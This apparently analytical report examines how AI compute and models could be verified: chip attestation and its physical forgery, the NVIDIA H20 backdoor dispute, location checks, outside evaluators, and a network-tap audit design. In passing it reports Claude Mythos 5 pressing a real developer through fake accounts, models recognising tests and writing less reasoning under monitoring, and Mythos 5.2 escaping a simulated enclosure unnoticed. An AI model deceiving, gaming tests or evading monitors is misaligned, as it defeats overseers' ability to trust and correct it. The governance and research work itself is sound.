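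With the root key, a maker could certify an impostor that is not a protected chip, and a customer who accepted the impostor's report would release secrets to the impostor. The power to issue updates matters almost as much, and a maker can lose control of it by accident. Unmitigated Risk reports that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors checked the signatures on such updates, which could have let malicious ones load. Reports include version numbers partly so that a customer can refuse a machine that still runs a faulty version.

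Some companies both make the chips and host the AI systems that run on them. Google designs accelerators, runs them in its own data centres and uses them for its Gemini models. An inspecting party that relied on reports from those chips would be trusting a root key held by the host, which could use it to forge the reports.

### When the host is the suspect

The hospital mainly fears a curious administrator, a hacker or another customer on the same machine. It has less reason to fear that the cloud company will take its own servers apart, because a company caught doing that could lose its whole business. Makers have designed their products for this situation, and many exclude physical attacks from their *threat model*, the list of dangers a product is supposed to withstand.

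SecurityWeek reported in October 2025 that researchers had shown that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestations, including those for NVIDIA accelerators. In arms control, the host is the party being inspected and has months alone with the machines, so it has that access.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the result. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice named after the research, Intel lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and maintains that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD also regards them as out of scope and does not plan to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which adds that nobody has found evidence of criminals using the technique. This position is defensible for a product sold to hospitals and banks, but an inspecting party most needs protection against physical attacks, and neither company promises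 it.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, divides the problem into three layers. Processor makers supply the first two, which keep data secret while a program runs and prove which software is running. Standard attestation does not cover the third, which would prove who physically controls the machine and that nobody has tampered with it. The post argues that before 2025 people could assume a valid attestation report meant the machine was untouched, but that they no longer can.

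Engineers are working on ways to prove where a chip is housed. *Mind the Gap*, from the research collective Flashbots, proposes a protocol that combines the chip maker's root of trust with a second one from the data centre operator. A customer would then know that its program was running on a genuine chip and that the chip was in a guarded building, such as one run by a large cloud company. Intel has announced a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement.

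This helps a customer who trusts the cloud company but deals with it through someone they don't know, such as a small firm that claims to have rented machines there. It doesn't help an inspecting party when the data centre operator is the host, because the operator being inspected supplies the second signature. Someone else would have to supply it, relying on seals, cameras and visits, and the inspecting party would again face the problems that the IAEA has with its own equipment.

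Attestation still has some value against a dishonest host because it exposes mistakes and simple tricks, such as a server with altered firmware. To defeat it, a host has to interfere with hardware. That interference takes skilled staff, who might talk, and may leave marks that an inspector could find. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any method. But they also list severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and warn that states might have to replace insecure chips.

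### What a genuine report can show about a model

Even if nobody has tampered with the chips, the inspecting party needs a report about the model, but the usual measurement covers only the software that loads at start-up. A general serving program gives the same measurement whichever model it later opens.

The host could solve this with a program that hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the signed report. The inspecting party would compare this hash with that of the model that passed the safety tests. It would also have to study the program closely enough to know that it hashes the weights it uses and cannot switch to others later. A large model runs across many chips, so the program would have to account for every part of the weights on every chip. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems. An inspector who can verify a machine's system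 software still needs to establish what work the machine is doing and where the model and data are, even if the host tries to disguise them.

Confidential computing can also hinder an inspector, because it is designed to hide a customer's work from the machine's owner. If a cloud company rents 5,000 accelerators to a customer under these protections, it can truthfully tell an inspector that it does not know whether the customer is training a model. The inspector would have to get an attestation from the customer's program, but the customer may be in another country and outside the agreement.

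### The H20 dispute

Inspectors also have to ask whether a chip maker can be neutral between states. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "back doors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had lifted a block on its sale about two weeks earlier. According to a report carried by CTV News, the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely.

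According to the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down was already mature. The regulator did not describe a back door found in an H20.

NVIDIA denied the allegation at once and set out its case a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers, because anyone who discovered it could use it. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found basic flaws in the design, and NVIDIA says the mere existence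 of government access undermined users' confidence.

Chinese officials also had several reasons to stay suspicious that August. An American official said that software or physical changes to make chips easier to track were being discussed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relayed a report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The authorities had added the devices to shipments they were investigating, so the devices were not evidence of a back door in NVIDIA's design, but they did show that the American government was willing to hide trackers among NVIDIA's products.

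Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites people who said that by 12 August Beijing had sent firms notices discouraging use of the H20, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. Security may not have been the only motive, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Nobody outside NVIDIA can settle whether the H20 has a back door. No public evidence shows one, but engineers cannot prove that a chip this complex lacks one. Under an inspection agreement that relied on NVIDIA's attestation, China would therefore have to accept a denial that it cannot check.

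### Checking where a chip is

The American proposals that alarmed the Chinese regulator concern location, because the United States wants to know whether chips sold to one country have ended up in another. In the simplest technical check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away.

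For example, if a server in Singapore gets a signed answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The host can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but not closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The secret key is again the weak point, because a host that copied it out of the chip could move the chip elsewhere and leave a small device in Singapore to answer in its place.

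The location check is also accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from another in the same city. Nor can the check show who is using the chip, which may be someone on another continent. For an AI agreement, it could help establish how many declared chips are still in roughly the right place, and therefore how much computing power the host has, but not what the chips compute.

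In December 2025 NVIDIA described its monitoring service as optional software that customers would install, and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported around then that the software could use the chips' confidential computing features to show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the service, called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States. It said the tool lets customers verify the location of their chips for audits by the American export control agency. The service covers more than 100,000 accelerators, but NVIDIA has not given a start date or explained what will happen to companies that refuse.

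Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The draft allows facility inspections, company statements or timed signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in private, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking.

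The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" inspections as one acceptable mechanism, but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a smuggler could bring the chips back for the day of the inspection. Rehman has no legal training, but the same concern led American financial regulators to require surprise examinations. This version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. A House amendment offered in June by Huizenga (2026), a congressman from Michigan, would begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms, covering both illegal access to chips and their illegal diversion.

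In early December 2026, the bill was close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed on 3 December, and *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) also records his support. At a hearing the same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

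### A maker with a home government

NVIDIA's 2026 product, Fleet Intelligence, does not contradict the company's 2025 denial. It is visible software that an operator installs, not a hidden switch. It can read a chip's data but cannot change its settings, and NVIDIA has published the code of the program that runs on the operator's servers. A Chinese official could still point out that a tool NVIDIA had called optional became compulsory for some foreign customers within a year, to support American audits.

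NVIDIA does not present itself as neutral between states. In the announcement of 30 November, Huang called protecting American national security one of the company's core priorities. NVIDIA also created a team to work with the American intelligence and national security community, drawing on experience from earlier government posts. An American company has good reasons to do this, but a body serving both the American and Chinese governments could not do the same.

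A Chinese chipmaker would create the same problem in reverse. If a data centre in Shenzhen used Huawei's accelerators, Huawei would hold the root key, and American inspectors would have to consider whether the Chinese government could order it to certify a false report. Attestation is most promising where the inspecting party and the host both accept the chipmaker, such as when an American regulator checks an American developer. Even then, NVIDIA would have a conflict of interest in some cases, because it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

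The parties could try to depend less on the maker. Baker and colleagues call for openly published designs for the security parts of a chip, and for a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design. If leading makers adopted such designs, each side could examine them. The parties would still have to agree on who holds the root key, and chips already in service would not benefit.

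They also advise caution about devices that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest that any enforcement should need the approval of several parties. This addresses the more serious part of China's complaint. A state might tolerate a rival learning where its chips are, but it is unlikely to accept that the rival could turn them off during a crisis.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about digital verification as a whole. They expect that, with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data centre computing within a few years, partly by installing purpose-built monitoring devices. They point out that cryptography already supports verification across the whole internet. However, the internet's certificates mostly solve an easier problem, such as assuring a bank's customer that she has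 reached the bank's server, which she trusts the bank to run. An inspecting party already knows whose server it has reached and wants to know what the owner is doing with it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has tried to reassure outsiders about Private Cloud Compute, a service it controls almost entirely. It introduced the service in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. Apple designs the server chips, runs the service and writes the software on both the servers and the phones. Without some further check, users would have to trust Apple not to keep or read their requests.

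Apple responds to this problem by publishing what its servers run. It records the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log, and it cannot remove entries without being noticed. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose measurement is in the log. Apple has also promised to release each version of the software for inspection within 90 days of logging it, and it offers rewards of up to $1 million to researchers who find serious flaws. To send one user's requests to a server running altered software, Apple would have to add that software's measurement to the public log.

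Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so that a phone can check one entry without downloading the rest. For a log with *n* entries, the phone needs about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. Everyone has to see the same hash at the top of the tree, so if Apple showed researchers one log and a targeted user another, it would risk being caught by anyone who compared the two top hashes.

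Even with publication, users must still trust Apple's hardware. Apple issues the certificates for its own servers, so it could in principle certify a machine that reports a false measurement. To limit this risk, Apple photographs each server's components in detail before sealing the server and checks them again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The phone that checks the log also runs Apple's software. The log therefore gives little assurance to a user who believes that Apple would cheat on all of these points at once.

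An AI developer could copy part of this arrangement by logging a hash of its serving software and of the model's weights. If it replaced a tested model and its servers reported accurately, the log would show a new hash. But while Apple can let outsiders study its server software, a developer will not publish its weights, so the hash would show only that the model had changed. The inspecting party would need to test the new model in a secure facility and confirm that its hash matched the one in the log.

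Apple's phones also enforce the rule themselves by sending no requests to a server that fails the check. Business customers of an AI developer could do the same by having their software refuse any server that does not attest to running an approved model. The developer would then lose revenue as soon as its reports stopped, before any government had to react. This would not work for a model that the developer used only for its own research, because there would be no outside customers to refuse it.

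## Who holds the instruments in frontier AI oversight today?

Developers test their own frontier AI models and publish the results. Independent evaluators read those results or query the models, and government institutes run tests, often before release. These outside checks rarely involve a device in a data centre. The model normally stays on computers the developer owns or rents, so the developer is the host.

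### Company system cards

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers subjects including weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also raised its estimate of the risk that the model's own misbehaviour would cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low".

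AI developers do publish unwelcome findings, but they choose the tests, see the results first and decide what to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged this limit, saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) likens system cards to the extra trade and research data that some states volunteer to the IAEA. Both depend on the reporting party's willingness to disclose. But the IAEA can check what a state volunteers against the agency's own inspection data and open sources, while a reader of a system card usually has no inspection data to check it against.

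### Outside evaluators

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, has worked under several sets of terms in 2026, and the differences show how much depends on which party holds each power.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

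Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for their October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, but readers know this only because METR was able to publish a statement saying so.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require them to redact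 some sensitive information.

A redaction can change a conclusion's meaning as much as a veto can, so it matters whether the evaluator may tell readers about it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

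The same assessment shows what an evaluator gains from seeing the private version. Anthropic's public report that August said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was compatible with these numbers, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported.

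Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that the embedded team can act as a check, objecting that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but these criteria don't cover social ties.

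The powers are currently divided as follows:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Whose equipment | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The developer's | The developer |
| METR's review of 20 October | METR, from Anthropic's report | No access to Anthropic's systems | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's embedded team | METR | Anthropic's | METR, subject to some redactions |
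| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute's test environment, usually with the model on the developer's servers | The institute, which sometimes withholds names |

METR's embedded team has the deepest access in the table but works entirely on Anthropic's equipment. Whoever administers a computer can usually see what its user does, so Anthropic could in principle learn which records the team was examining before it reached a conclusion. The team may well notice a clumsy attempt to mislead it, since its members can talk to employees and compare internal documents, but it has no independent way to measure what the chips are doing.

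### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, tests many models before release. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the test environments AISI builds and runs itself. AISI therefore controls the questions, the simulated computers and the record of what the model did in those environments.

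An accident in 2026 showed both the value and the danger of this control. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual hacking safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

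AISI published its account on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's analysis, although the episode embarrassed both. It then paused its most dangerous hacking tests while it tightened security, and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. An inspector that owns its instrument also has to stop using that instrument if it proves unsafe.

AISI publishes some test results without naming the developers. Its first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models but presented aggregated results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its December 2026 report includes results for a model code-named DERWENT without identifying the developer, as the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 notes in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Withholding names probably helps the institute get access to models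 before release, but it prevents outsiders from holding the unnamed companies to account.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jake Taylor, who helped establish it and now runs an AI company, thinks its founders put their staff in the wrong place. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he writes that the evaluators needed to work inside and alongside the developers but had neither the money nor the access. He compares present practice to testing a wafer only at the end of a chip factory's production line, which shows that the wafer has failed but not at which step.

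In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary, classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model meets a secret threshold, the government asks a participating developer for access for up to 30 days before the model's first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessment, because they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

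A compulsory test may not be much stronger than a voluntary one if the tester lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A government could therefore weaken the requirement by leaving posts at CAISI empty, without having to repeal it.

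On 29 September, the leaders of large American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

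### European and Californian law

The European Union has gone further than voluntary access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to evaluate *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. Article 92 allows an evaluation to investigate risks on a European scale, or to judge compliance when a developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can ask for access through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

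A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict the model's sale in Europe. METR has no such remedy when a developer denies it access. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which an agreement would treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to install a power meter, a network tap or any other permanent device in a data centre. A lawyer might argue that "technical means" covers more than an interface, but the article concerns access to a model, and a developer could contest any wider reading. If the Commission evaluates a model through an interface, the developer's own machines supply every answer.

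California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of grave dangers. Those employees may be the state's best independent source, since they can report evidence without going through the company's management.

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, assessed SB 53 in November. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. They call the law a critical first step, and similar frameworks have followed in New York and Illinois. But they also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 53 gives the state no instrument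 of its own inside a data centre, so verification still depends heavily on what companies and their staff report.

### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that the law require arrangements like METR's. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, as a precedent.

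In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole.

The technical case for embedding evaluators is good. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company's staff may have used earlier versions for months. An outsider who tests the final version also learns little about whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal systems. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but Taylor makes much the same argument from his experience in government.

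Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term refers to an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large developer might welcome costly requirements if it already meets them and its smaller rivals do not. Amodei had written in September that his company's support for regulation sometimes attracted this accusation.

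The charge concerns motive, and a self-interested company can still propose a useful rule. How serious the charge is depends on who would appoint and dismiss the evaluators. Companies with that power would have the same influence over evaluators as the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors. If a public authority held it instead, embedding evaluators would take power away from the companies, including Anthropic. The comparison with banks also depends on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

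Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a developer-funded standards body that would test models companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor raises a related objection, that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

### Grading assurance by reliance on the company's word

Audits with the same title can offer very different levels of assurance, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, wants auditors to state the level openly. Its founder, Miles Brundage, and his colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, close to much of current practice. At higher levels, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. The highest, which rival states would need for a treaty, involves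 continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

By this measure, METR's review of 20 October ranked near the bottom, because it took the facts in Anthropic's report largely as given. The embedded team should rank higher because it can compare those facts with internal records. It still falls well short of the top level, because the company controls the computers that display those records and could alter the records if it were determined to deceive.

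A grade would help a minister or an insurer who has no time to study an auditor's methods, but it cannot make a vague claim checkable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She thinks outside groups could usefully verify such claims, but that the discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science. An auditor could check that a data centre serves model M much more easily than that model M will not resist human control.

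### Is the tested model the deployed one?

Even the easier claim is difficult to check from outside. Suppose a regulator sends model M 5,000 questions through the developer's *application programming interface* (API), a connection that lets other programs send questions and receive answers, and all the answers are acceptable. The regulator then knows that some system on the developer's servers gave those answers, but can't tell from the replies whether it was M, because the developer's software adds the name "M" to each one.

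A dishonest developer could recognise the regulator's account and send its questions to a safer model. Asking more test questions from the same account would not expose this. The regulator could instead open ordinary accounts under other names, ask the same questions and compare the answers.

A model's answers to the same question often vary, so the comparison has to be statistical. If M answers yes to a question 70% of the time and a substitute does so 60% of the time, the regulator needs about 360 answers from each to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The developer might also give the substitute to only some customers. If 5% of customers received it, a regulator with 20 secret accounts would have a 64% chance that at least one was affected. With 60 accounts, the chance would be 95%.

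Developers have ordinary reasons to run several versions of a model, so a difference between the tested and deployed versions would not prove cheating. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested overall risk on Mythos, the more permissive version, while the general public uses Fable. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to find out the worst a model can do, but the safeguards need a separate test. The developer could also replace the model the day after the test.

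Matching answers suggest that the company treated the regulator's account like the others, at least for those questions on those days. The regulator cannot use them to learn about models the company keeps for its own staff, or to verify which weights produced the answers.

The regulator could require the developer to declare in writing that the tested and deployed models are identical, with a penalty for a false declaration. That would deter some companies, but the regulator would still be relying on the company's word. An embedded evaluator could check the deployment records to see which file of weights the servers were supposed to load. Faking those records would require the help of more employees than making a false declaration. Technical proof of which weights produced an answer would require instruments inside the data centre.

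### When the model recognises the test

Even if the regulator could be sure it was testing the right model, the model might behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Frontier models can often infer that an artificial task is a test, so this can happen without anyone deliberately designing it.

In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's report on the institute's findings of 2 December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

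In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a definite choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Investigators obtained this figure by examining the model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored each transcript (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator with only an API could not repeat the measurement, which requires access to the model's internals.

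A simple calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs but considers the possibility of a test in 960 of them. Only the other 40 runs show how it acts when it hasn't considered that possibility. At the usual 95% confidence level, 40 clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as 7% in such cases. The problem is smaller if the model also suspects a test during ordinary work, because its behaviour in the two settings would then be more alike.

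When AISI and Anthropic investigated the August incident, models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Evaluators have often relied on a model's chain of thought to see whether it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Its GPT-6 Astra can also solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than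 AISI had expected.

Monitoring only a model's actions also has drawbacks. In AISI's weakest simulated enclosure, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

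A model can recognise an artificial task from a neutral body as easily as one from its developer, so changing who owns the test questions would not solve this problem. Evaluators could make their tests more realistic, or study records of ordinary use, which contain no test to recognise. But those records include customers' private conversations, and developers have strong reasons not to hand them over.

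## How could ownership be divided inside an AI data centre?

An inspecting party could rely less on tests if it could check records of ordinary use without reading customers' conversations. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, describes a way to do this by dividing the powers of ownership over each part of the system. Each side supplies the computers it relies on, and the other side watches everything those computers send. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of catastrophe from AI. He or she asks specialists to point out mistakes in the draft.

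The design is for rival states and makes worst-case assumptions about both. It assumes that the host is a government acting together with all its AI companies, and that the inspecting party is a similar alliance that would steal the model's weights if it could. But both want to keep any cheating secret, which makes defence easier. A host that wants to stay in the agreement has to escape detection every time, while an open attacker can try as often as it likes.

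### One request, from arrival to audit

Suppose a customer sends model M a contract and asks it to find mistakes. The message reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The message then passes through the inspecting party's network tap on its way to the chips.

The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. It does nothing else, and nobody can reprogram it. Its circuits are too simple to detect where the customer's message ends and the next file transfer begins. The model's answer leaves by the same cable, so the tap hashes it too.

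Only the hashes go to the inspecting party. Each side notes when a hash arrives, because if the tap attached the times itself, a dishonest builder could hide information in their last digits. The host also computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending what it should.

The host keeps the records themselves, including the contract. It also writes a *manifest*, a list that matches the hashes to particular questions, answers and files. The inspecting party doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the audit tests it.

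Some weeks later, the inspecting party happens to pick this answer for checking. The audit takes place in a sealed room inside the data centre, which might hold only three racks of equipment. The host trusts one small cluster of computers in the room, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The audit has six steps:

1. The inspecting party sends the hashes it has chosen into the room over a one-way link.
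2. The host supplies the matching records, the model's weights and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
3. Each cluster hashes the records and compares the results with the commitments and the manifest.
4. Each cluster runs the model on the question again and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
5. Each cluster applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list or whether the customer wanted help with a weapon.
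6. If the verdicts match, the room releases the agreed result, which may be no more than the list of hashes it has checked.

The inspecting party learns that the answer passed, and its staff never see the contract.

In the earlier paper by Cankaya and colleagues, the host sends its records to a separate secure facility. If the records go to a room on site instead, not even encrypted copies have to leave the building. But every data centre then needs its own room, and each room is another place where secrets could leak.

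The parties can also reanalyse old records with better software, so a host that cheats today has to guess what analysts will be able to detect years from now. Daley's worry about stored data applies less here, because the records stay with the host. But both sides would have to sign each new program before it ran in the room, so the agreement would need to limit the host's right to refuse.

### Who builds, holds and checks each part

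| Part | Who supplies it | Who holds it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Inspecting party | Host, under joint monitoring | Host, by computing the same hashes |
| Records and manifest | Host | Host | All three clusters, from a random sample |
| Commitments | Inspecting party's tap | Both sides keep copies | Each side, against its own copy |
| Relay that forwards the hashes | Host | Host | Inspecting party, by comparing what went in with what came out |
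| Clusters in the audit room | Host, inspecting party and third party, one each | Host, under joint monitoring | Each party, by comparing outputs |
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Either side | Host, under joint monitoring | Both sides, by taking samples to a laboratory |

The table leaves out the host's AI chips because neither side has to trust them. If a chip has run the wrong model, the re-computation should show it.

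Physical custody is still difficult to divide. The host owns the building, so the design depends on continuously monitoring who enters and which devices they touch, as well as the taps' cables and the outer perimeter. Cankaya suggests cameras, sensors and perhaps guards of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the optical parts and seals. Neither side would trust a chip the other had made, even after inspecting it.

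The two sides therefore have to agree on guards, cables and walls, but not on a trustworthy chip. The IAEA has to negotiate similar arrangements with each host. The host can also still switch everything off. The inspecting party would notice at once, because the hashes would stop arriving, but it could not restart them.

### Watching the other side's device through glass

The design uses optical splitters to let one side monitor the other's equipment. In the simplest kind, a manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that light entering one leaves through both. This kind has no chip or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

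A splitter on the tap's output gives the host an exact copy of everything the tap sends. The host compares this copy with hashes it has computed itself, so it would immediately detect any extra message. But a tap built to leak information could still hide a message by slightly varying the timing or wavelength of its light while keeping the digital content correct. This is a physical analogue of Simmons's subliminal channel.

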